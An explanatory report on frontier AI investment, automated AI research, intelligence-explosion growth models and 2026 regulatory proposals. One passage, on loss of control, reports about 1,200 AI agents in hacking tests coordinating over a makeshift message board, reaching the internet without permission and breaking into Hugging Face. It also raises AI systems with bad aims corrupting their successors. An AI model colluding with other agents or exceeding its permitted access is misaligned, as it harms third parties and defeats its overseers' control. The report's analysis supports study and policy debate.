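# Investment in artificial general intelligence, the risk of an intelligence explosion, and the case for early regulation

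## What the concern is and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. A few companies are spending very large sums to build it, and they increasingly use their current AI systems to do research for the next ones. Some researchers, officials and company leaders fear that this practice could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development so much that years of progress happen in months or less. Governments would then have no time to write rules, so they would need to prepare them beforehand. Critics doubt that the acceleration will happen, or think that rules written this early would address the wrong problems.

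The companies in question are the frontier developers, which train some of the most capable AI models. In September 2026, the California congressman Ro Khanna was planning a bill to create an agency that would oversee the models of four of them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI (Stan, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, 2026).

A model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training, which means repeatedly adjusting the program's internal numbers, using huge amounts of data, until its output improves. The largest training runs can take three months or more. Training uses compute, the computing power of specialised chips in data centres. So does running the finished model on a task, and so do the experiments that test a research idea before a full training run. A company trains a model once but can then run as many copies as its chips allow, so automated AI research, in which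 AI systems instead of people do the work of building better AI, could grow very large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI systems match expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, one frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of millions of these researchers.

Systems that specialize in AI research could start an intelligence explosion before AGI exists, and AGI could be one of the results. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automatable before most other work, because it happens on computers, has many clear measures of success, and is the work AI companies know best.

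### The argument in five claims

Few people who voice the concern lay it out in full. One of the more complete short versions is the press release for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which ran as the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. In a few lines it goes from AI that can automate research, to companies racing ahead with hundreds of billions of dollars, to a demand that Congress act before it is too late. Taken apart, the argument has five steps:

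1. Investment buys research capacity. Money pays for chips, data centres and staff, and with these a developer can train larger models and test more ideas.
2. AI takes over AI research. Systems that already write code and run experiments go on to do most or all of the work of building better AI.
3. The resulting feedback can accelerate progress sharply. Better systems do more and better research, which produces better systems again.
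4. Competing firms will not stop by themselves, since a firm that slows down alone gives up its position to a rival.
5. Lawmaking is slower than the acceleration, so governments must prepare controls beforehand.

What money buys and how much research AI systems do are empirical questions that company records could largely answer. Whether the feedback produces a sharp acceleration is also an empirical question, but nobody has yet observed a fully automated AI laboratory, so the evidence consists of economic models and historical data. The claim about competition is a forecast of how firms will behave. The claim about law is partly factual. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, states the factual part in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), where he writes that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from "an amusing toy" to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The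 rest is a judgement, which no measurement can settle, that controls which arrive too late would do more damage than controls which turn out to be needless or badly aimed.

The conclusion also depends on some links more than others. If AI systems stall at the parts of research that need judgement, or each advance makes the next so much harder that the feedback dies away, AI might still improve quickly, but ordinary legislation would have some chance of keeping up. The case for special controls drawn up in advance would then be much weaker. There would also be less need for legal controls if firms could agree to slow down and could check one another. A fall in investment would probably delay the process but might not stop an acceleration already under way. Chan and colleagues focus on a software-driven explosion, in which AI systems find better algorithms, data and training methods while the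 stock of chips stays roughly constant.

In November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote to the prime minister about a risk that exists even if AI progress never accelerates. Inc. Russia summarised the letter. If AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can check, which requires only partial automation, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and any errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

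### Good's passage and the gap in it

In 1951, Alan Turing speculated that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", as Muehlhauser notes in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). The idea of an intelligence explosion came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked on Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. Good sketched it in 1959, gave talks on it in 1962 and 1963, and finished revising his paper in May 1964, according to the author's note in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

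Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which most later writers date to 1965, opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations leave out this condition, though a book excerpt on Bookmate includes it.

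Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His premises show that the machine could design a better one, but not how much better it would be, how long the work would take or how much harder the next step would be. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on. The machines would keep improving themselves forever without human help, but the total gain would never reach 20 points. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue that an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if the process runs short of inputs such as compute, data or human labour. Evidence that AI systems are taking over research therefore does not by itself show that an intelligence explosion will follow.

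Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s and may have coined it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argued that the key issue is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much additional ability a system gains when it uses the ability it has to make better minds.

He illustrated this with the first nuclear pile, though he warned that he was not arguing by analogy. Enrico Fermi's team brought the pile to a sustained reaction in Chicago in December 1942. The key number is k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for an orderly shutdown. It was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerge after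 a delay. Without that delay, the same k would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. So the speed of a chain reaction depends on both the return from each round and how long a round takes. For AI, the length of a round is the generation time, from one system to the better one it helps to build.

Yudkowsky described three outcomes, depending on the returns. Low returns lead to a "fizzle", in which each further gain requires exponentially more effort and millions of artificial geniuses accomplish little more than one. Middling returns lead to "combustion", in which AI speeds up economic growth gradually enough to give people some chance to react. With high returns, a system improves its own algorithms or acquires more hardware fast enough to outpace everything around it. He defended a version of this last case in which a single AI rewrites itself. The scenario under discussion in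 2026 is more like a company, with many copies of a model writing code and running experiments in a data centre, and the next model joining the work when it is ready.

### How the idea reached governments in 2026

For decades, the people writing about intelligence explosions were mostly computer scientists, philosophers, futurists and, later, economists. AI companies were largely responsible for bringing the subject into politics. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, a forecast that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) relayed to policymakers in Washington. The next month Anthropic published a report on its own progress toward this and planned to raise the matter with lawmakers, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

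In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed. Chan and colleagues published their paper the same month. Its 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Clark, and the academic AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

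Sanders and Casar presented their bill on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence (roughly, AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains) and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. The Los Angeles Times noted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. The day before the bill was presented, President Trump had told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

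On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he named recursive self-improvement as the reason. The AI Security Institute was more guarded in the letter behind the speech. It believed that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to control them but was "highly uncertain", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. According to Inc. Russia's summary, the institute also conceded that shortages of compute and data might slow progress and that many of its figures were the developers' own estimates.

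The companies that warn about AI building itself also sell AI, and a market leader has a reason to want its competitors to stop. The Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* raised this suspicion about Anthropic, though it judged the company's leaders sincere.

### What "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion" mean

The bills and speeches rely on the term "recursive self-improvement", which has no settled meaning. As METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, observed in July 2026, everyone agrees that it involves AI models' capabilities feeding back into how the models improve. People disagree about how much feedback the term requires.

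On the loosest definition of recursive self-improvement, any use of AI to help build AI counts. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that engineers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Cunningham and colleagues reply that a test this loose could admit almost any technology in history. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for full autonomy, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without people. Another definition requires growth faster than exponential, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. A laboratory could meet one of these two stricter definitions without the other, since progress might slow every year with no human researchers or accelerate with them still there. Cunningham's *Definitions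 of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that Clark has used both a "maximalist" sense, in which AI designs its successor alone, and a "prosaic" sense, in which the AI labs' productivity compounds.

This explains how some apparently contradictory claims can both be right. Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. A month later, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The choice of definition also largely determines what a law would cover. Khanna's planned ban on models that recursively self-improve would outlaw everyday practice at every frontier developer under the loosest definition, but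 would apply to no disclosed system under Anthropic's. The most useful general definition is the broad one, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then help to build the next ones. It leaves open how much of the work humans still do.

Cunningham and colleagues study self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. They avoid the phrase "intelligence explosion" in their own analysis. Self-sustaining acceleration is a condition for a software-driven explosion, and it too can fade.

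"Intelligence explosion" has two current meanings. Chan and colleagues use it for years of progress made in months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use it for capability that goes to infinity in finite time, as it does in certain growth equations. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. No real system could do this, because some problems can't be solved until others are, and chips can only run so fast. But an explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense could begin, run for a year or two and then level off, and it would still overwhelm a legislature. From here on, this report uses the term in their sense, although they admit that they have no precise test for when an explosion has begun.

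### The three feared harms

Chan and colleagues point out that an intelligence explosion could also bring medical cures and other benefits years or decades sooner, so slowing it could delay those benefits. They fear three kinds of harm.

Society may be unable to adapt in time. Dangers such as AI-assisted biological attacks could arrive early, while many defences still depend on slow physical work. For example, a virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture, distribute and inject a vaccine. In computer security, attack and defence might keep pace with each other because both are largely digital.

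People may lose control of AI systems. As they do less of the AI research themselves, they lose chances to notice faults and eventually the expertise to fix them. A system with bad aims could also corrupt the development of its successors. A small example of lost control came in 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had assigned to separate hacking tests coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

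Courts, competitors and rival states may lose the ability to restrain an actor that can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre them. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, which could tempt its rivals to strike first. A small group with secret access to the best systems might get around its own country's institutions. The danger shrinks if others acquire similar systems quickly.

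## How investment turns into AI research capacity

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company must publish before selling shares to the public, is the fullest public record of what a frontier developer buys. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and made an operating loss of $693 million. It therefore spent about $17 billion, of which $8.95 billion (53%) went to compute and infrastructure.

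Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated how that compute bill divides. About 14 cents of each dollar Anthropic spent went on running Claude, its AI model, for paying customers. Free users accounted for at most 4 cents. At least 35 cents went on training, research and Claude's work inside the company. The other 47 cents covered staff, marketing, the cut that cloud companies take for reselling Claude, data and everything else.

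Most research compute goes into experiments, meaning training that does not directly shape a public product, rather than the final training of the models that customers use. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

Developers also need compute to run AI systems that do research, but outsiders have almost no data on this use. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have been 1% or less at the start, and it may still have been small at the end.

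Developers can move compute between these uses. Anthropic runs its compute as one pool for all purposes, so chips bought to serve customers can run experiments or AI researchers instead. Even ordinary commercial spending therefore adds to the capacity a developer could switch to research.

Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of how fast the inputs have grown:

| Input | Growth | Remarks |
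|---|---|---|
| AI chips worldwide, by computing power | 3.3 times a year | Doubles every seven months |
| Compute for training notable models | 4–5 times a year | Since 2010, with little data after 2024 |
| Staff at frontier developers | 2–3 times a year | Covers all employees, not only researchers |
| Compute for running AI researchers | Unknown | OpenAI's 100-fold rise is in its share of research compute |
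| Data | Unknown | Developers publish almost nothing on what they pay |

Staff are the hardest of these to keep multiplying. Frontier developers employ thousands of researchers, and if a company with 2,000 of them tripled that number every year, it would need almost half a million after five years. Few people can do this work, so spending more on staff mostly raises their pay. Automating AI research would remove that limit, because a developer could then add research labour by buying or renting chips. The 35 cents would pay for much of the research workforce as well as its equipment.

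The chips take time to arrive, however. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its capacity in late 2026 depended largely on commitments from 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a data centre campus drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion. For a typical training campus, roughly two-thirds of the cost is computing equipment and the rest is land, buildings and power supply.

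### How much money there was in 2026

Anthropic rents much of its compute from larger technology companies. Five of the biggest builders of data centres, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent Alphabet, raised their combined capital spending from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expected the total to pass $800 billion in 2026. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that the five companies spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, more than double what they spent a year earlier.

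That was $31.8 billion more than their businesses generated in cash. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, had projected from the companies' accounts that their capital spending would overtake their cash from operations. Between mid-2023 and early 2026, capital spending grew about 70% a year, while cash from operations grew about 23%. All five companies were still profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life. But to keep raising their spending, they would have to use savings, borrow or sell new shares. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion.

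The developers also raised very large sums. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that Anthropic was privately valued at $965 billion in May. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. The rocket company SpaceX, which is also building AI data centres, raised $86 billion when it listed in June, and Anthropic's own listing could raise as much as $100 billion.

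These amounts overlap, so adding them would overstate the total. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and also sell it computing power, so the same dollar can be counted once as an investment in Anthropic, again in Anthropic's compute bill, and a third time when Amazon spends the revenue on a data centre.

Some start-ups exist to build AI that improves itself. One of them, Recursive, has reportedly raised $650 million. Anthropic spent about that much on compute every two weeks in the first half of 2026, so a start-up of this size would need better ideas than the leaders, or a form of self-improvement that uses much less compute, to beat them. Money for self-improvement also goes to established companies. Mowshowitz, a commentator who read Anthropic's filing closely, concluded that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", by which he means recursive self-improvement. The company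 told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this.

### The comparison with the Manhattan and Apollo programmes

Chan and colleagues write that frontier AI companies are deploying more capital, as a fraction of US gross domestic product (GDP), than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program combined. They cite a 2025 blog post by the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz, *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, which gives figures of 1.6% of GDP for AI infrastructure, 0.9% for the Manhattan Project in its peak year and 0.7% for Apollo in its peak year. By those figures, AI spending equals the combined total for the two projects but does not exceed it.

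The official figures for the two programmes are lower. In *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a report for Congress, Stine (2009) calculated that each peaked at 0.4% of GDP. The two peaks add up to 0.8%, half of Tunguz's figure for AI.

Capital spending of $800 billion in 2026 is about 2.5% of US GDP, well above even the higher estimate for the two programmes. Stine put their total cost at about $120 billion in 2008 dollars. The five technology companies spent more than that in one quarter, even after adjusting for inflation.

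So the claim is correct for 2026, but it compares different kinds of spending. The government programmes each had one goal and no customers. The companies' data centres also run online shops, advertising and office software, and much of their AI computing goes to answering customers' questions. Some of the data centres are outside the United States. Nobody has published a total for AI research alone. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion in half a year on research, training and internal use of compute, an annual rate of about 0.04% of GDP. Several developers spending that much would together still fall short of Apollo's peak share of GDP.

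### How capability pays for more compute

A more capable model can earn more revenue or raise investors' hopes, bringing in money that the developer uses to buy compute and train a still more capable model. Because of this feedback loop, investment matters more to the argument than a one-time injection of outside money would.

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, while its compute bill was a little under four times as large. It earned $0.40 per dollar spent on compute in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. But Cunningham and colleagues note that most of the money AI developers spend comes from investors who expect future revenue, rather than from current revenue. Financing can therefore arrive years before the revenue meant to justify it, and it can disappear before the technology has changed.

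For the economy as a whole, the loop has barely begun. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that the data centre boom had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because the country imports most of the equipment. Including the effect of rising share prices brought the estimate to about 0.6%. Almost all of this came from spending on AI or prompted by it, not from AI doing useful work. Furman describes the signs of higher productivity as "debatable and not large". Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

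Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough to produce a self-sustaining acceleration. They measure a loop's strength by how much further improvement a 1% improvement in capability produces. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1% more capability raises a firm's revenue by 0.5%, that its stock of chips grows by the same percentage as its revenue, and that 1% more training compute raises capability by 0.4%. The initial 1% improvement then produces a further improvement of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2%, so the loop has a strength of 0.2.

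In their model, AI progress keeps accelerating if the strengths of three loops add up to more than 1:

- **Software:** better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.
- **Money for training:** more capable AI raises output, which pays for training compute and brings in data, and these raise capability directly.
- **Money for research:** more capable AI raises output, which pays for experiments and for running AI researchers, and these find better algorithms.

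The software loop and the loop that pays for research both weaken if each discovery makes the next one harder. The loops' strengths add together, so a software loop of 0.8 would not be enough alone but would be enough if the two money loops contributed a combined 0.3. If AI added nothing to output, both money loops would be zero and the outcome would depend entirely on the software loop.

Nobody knows the true sum. Estimating the money loops requires five further measurements, including how much revenue or output a given gain in capability produces, and Cunningham and colleagues leave that to future work. They expect the money loops to be slower. A developer can use a better algorithm almost as soon as its AI systems find it, but in the money loops, money has to come in before someone can manufacture chips, find a site, connect it to the power grid and build the data center. Anthropic orders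 12 to 18 months ahead, which is enough time for a developer to complete four to six consecutive three-month training runs.

### Whether more money makes an explosion more likely

The growth in chips, staff and revenue is good evidence that money makes AI progress faster. It doesn't by itself show that money makes an intelligence explosion more likely, because an explosion also requires advances in AI to speed up further advances enough that progress keeps accelerating.

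A standard formula from the economics of innovation, which Cunningham and colleagues use as their starting point, shows the difference:

rate of improvement = L^λ × A^φ

Here L is the amount of research labour, and A is algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a given level of capability requires. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If it is 0.5, doubling the staff makes progress about 1.4 times as fast. The exponent φ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is above 1, each percentage gain comes faster than the last, even with a constant staff. If it is below 1, percentage gains slow down unless the staff keeps growing. In industries from farming to semiconductors, φ has been well below 1. A larger budget raises L but doesn't change φ.

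Automation strengthens the feedback because better algorithms then also add to the research workforce. But the added strength comes from what the AI systems can do with their discoveries, not from the size of the budget. In the earlier example, a machine's successive redesigns add 10 points of ability, then 5, then 2.5. If more money doubled every step, the total would approach 40 points instead of 20, but still level off.

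The past two years fit this reading, though the evidence is rough. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate a gain of about 9% per point since early 2025, based on claims by Anthropic's engineers that are probably too high. Spending on data centres more than doubled in one year of that period, but the feedback was apparently still too weak to sustain acceleration. They think the feedback is getting stronger, so there is no guarantee that it will still be too weak in 2027.

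Money affects the chances of an intelligence explosion indirectly. More compute and staff produce capable models sooner, so AI can do most AI research earlier. If the feedback is strong enough at that point, investment will have determined when the explosion happens, and perhaps how well prepared governments are, but not whether it was possible. The feedback loops that run through money can also raise total feedback above 1 when software alone would not.

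Money matters most if progress depends on a growing supply of chips, for instance because larger models require larger experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once there is too little compute to use them. Automated research could not then produce an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, so investors would have to keep paying for more throughout. The most abrupt kind of explosion needs the least new money once it has begun, because progress that depends on new chips is limited by the pace of manufacturing and construction and is unlikely to fit years of advances into months.

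Large investment is therefore better evidence that automated AI research will come soon than that an explosion will follow it.

### What a fall in funding would change

In the autumn of 2026 investors began to doubt the boom. Alphabet's shares had already fallen more than 7% in a day in July, after the company raised its spending plans and reported more cash going out than coming in for the first time since its 2004 listing (Fortune, 2026). After the next round of quarterly results, the largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value, according to Finance.ua. Fund managers surveyed by Bank of America in November had made their biggest monthly cut in technology holdings since 2006, according to PYMNTS. Of those surveyed, 52% expected at least one of the big data centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to increase capital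 spending.

Data centers had also become unpopular. Some opponents wanted a moratorium on construction and others proposed milder limits, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*. Economists and investors expected the Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections to make construction slower and more expensive, but they expected companies to continue projects that already had permits. Local opposition had so far stopped only a small part of the boom. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American projects cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026. They value the last three years' cancellations at $85 billion, about a tenth of what the five companies were set to spend in 2026 alone.

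By early December, share prices had dropped, but AI spending was still rising. The research firm Capital Economics expected it to reach $1 trillion in 2027, although its chief North America economist thought it "very unlikely" that AI companies would earn the $2 trillion or so needed to justify such spending for long. Contracts also make a sudden stop harder. The biggest technology companies have committed to nearly $2.4 trillion of AI spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*.

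Economists disagree about whether AI investment is a bubble. In *A conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman* (Krugman, 2026), Bernstein called it "probably a bubble" and worried that companies that once funded their building from cash flow now borrow much more. Furman said he changes his mind from day to day, but keeps his savings in a global stock fund that includes AI companies.

If funding collapsed, the chips already in data centres would keep working. Since the money for them is already spent, it would make sense to run them as long as they earned more than their electricity and upkeep. If an owner went bankrupt, the creditors would probably rent or sell the machines to someone else. Developers would, however, lose the new chips they had expected. If the world's stock of compute had been growing by a factor of 3.3 each year and then stopped growing, developers would have about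 30% of the compute they had expected after one year, and about 9% after two.

Some developers could also carry on for a while without new investors. Anthropic's $131 billion would cover about seven years of compute at its early 2026 rate of spending, but it would run out much sooner once the company had to pay for the capacity it has ordered. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice its annualised second-quarter revenue. Without new funding or much higher revenue, Anthropic would probably have to renegotiate or shrink those contracts, and the companies building the data centres would lose a tenant they were counting on.

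The effects of a collapse would depend heavily on its timing. A collapse while people still did the essential parts of AI research would slow the growth of compute, probably put some researchers out of work, and delay full automation, which would give legislatures more time. A collapse after automation might do much less, since the scenario that most worries Chan and colleagues uses roughly the chips a developer already has. It could even help such a developer for a time. If customers cut back and rivals failed, computing power would become cheaper to rent, and the developer could use its own idle chips for research.

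## How AI that does AI research could speed up its own progress

A developer that cannot buy more chips can still get more out of the ones it has by improving its software. AI researchers use "software" broadly to include algorithms, training data, code and even the way a company runs its experiments. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI systems act as a larger and faster research staff. This staff finds better software, which allows the developer to run more AI systems or more capable ones.

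Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of a model as researchers. One trip round the loop could go like this:

1. The copies suggest changes to the software, write the code and run experiments to see which changes help.
2. One change works, and the model now needs half as much compute for the same task.
3. The developer switches every copy to the improved version. The same chips can now run 2,000 researchers, or 1,000 researchers at twice the speed.
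4. The larger staff looks for the next improvement.

Alternatively, the discovery in step 2 might make training cheaper, and the developer might use the savings to train a more capable model. The developer would then have the same number of researchers, but they could do work that the old ones could not, such as judging which experiments are worth running.

This kind of feedback is not new, since engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips. According to Chan and colleagues, AI may differ in how much of the work it does. A chip-design program speeds up part of an engineer's job and leaves the rest unchanged. If AI systems took over one research task after another, each software advance would speed up more of the research process. If AI did all the research, efficiency gains at the current pace would multiply the automated workforce by 100 within months or years. The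 number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

### Why software closes the loop faster than hardware

AI could also help to design better chips, or better ways of making them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes an idealised version of this loop that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out in 1985. Suppose chip speeds double every two years and AI takes over the work behind that progress. Each doubling then also doubles the speed of the AI researchers, so the next one takes half as long. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months.

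In practice, manufacturing and construction would delay this loop for years. Software improvements avoid that delay, although one that requires a new training run may still take months to produce results. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that software progress alone could plausibly keep accelerating, even if the stock of hardware stopped growing once AI could do all the research.

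Stopping the growth of hardware would remove one source of AI progress, though. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes in its simulations that half of recent AI progress came from more compute and half from better software. If that is right, software would have to improve twice as fast as it does now to keep AI progressing at its recent overall pace with no new chips.

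### How many researchers the chips could run

Chan and colleagues base their figure of millions of automated researchers on a short calculation. AI models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI has enough compute for running models to produce about 10^13 (ten trillion) tokens a day. In tests on AI research problems, models produced about 5 × 10^5 (500,000) tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the size of the workforce:

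10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

The estimate is 20 million. A day of expert research might take ten times as many tokens as assumed, or a tenth as many, so the range is 2 million to 200 million at today's running costs.

The ten trillion tokens are OpenAI's whole capacity, much of which presumably serves customers. But on the central estimate, even 1% of that capacity would run 200,000 AI researchers, 100 times the staff of a company of 2,000. If λ, the exponent for extra research labour in the last section's formula, were 0.5, and nothing else held the new researchers back, a staff 100 times as large would make progress 10 times as fast.

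A jump like that happens only once. Progress will keep speeding up afterwards only if each improvement adds enough to the research staff to make up for the next one being harder to find.

### The growth equation

Diminishing returns are the main reason to doubt that AI would speed up its own progress by doing AI research. Like older industries, AI research has already used up some of its easy gains. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, describes two such gains, each of which a developer can make only once: removing duplicated text from training data, and finding the right balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on.

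Chan and colleagues weigh the two effects with a version of the last section's formula:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software. If A doubles, the developer needs half as much compute for the same result. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate at which A rises. E is effective research labour, which counts people and AI systems together in units of one human researcher.

The exponent λ again measures how much extra labour helps. Ord explains that it is normally at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate work and have to coordinate. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and 1 − β replaces the earlier φ. If β is 1, a constant staff adds the same amount to A every month, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. With a larger β, progress slows sooner.

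As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. The economist Charles Jones, who introduced this kind of equation in 1995, suggested that technology had kept advancing exponentially because the population had grown exponentially too.

Full automation ties E to A instead. If the software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips run twice as many researchers. So E = kA, where k is a constant, and the equation becomes

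dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is another constant, equal to k^λ. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress speeds itself up. Doubling A doubles the research staff, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. When r is above 1, progress accelerates. When r is 1, progress continues at a constant percentage rate. When r is below 1, the automated researchers still help, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

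The weakest step in this derivation is E = kA. It holds if better software makes AI researchers cheaper to run. If better software makes them more capable instead, the equation depends on how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth, and Chan and colleagues admit that their assumption of proportionality is questionable. Tadepalli objects that treating quality as quantity implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord says the equation describes a "labour explosion" and not yet an intelligence explosion. He thinks this makes it something of a lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter whenever that was more productive.

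### What the estimates of r show

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r in three fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, and results by earlier estimates of how fast the field's software had improved. They then calculated the values of λ and β that best fit both. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

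The table also includes an estimate by Tadepalli and two others he lists for comparison, one from a study of computer chess by Erdil and colleagues.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Made by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Reinforcement learning | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 | Ho and Whitfill |
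| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Forethought |
| Compute needed to run AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one of the six ranges is entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method for language models, using OpenAI's growth instead of paper counts. From late 2022, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the software efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. These figures give an r just under 1.

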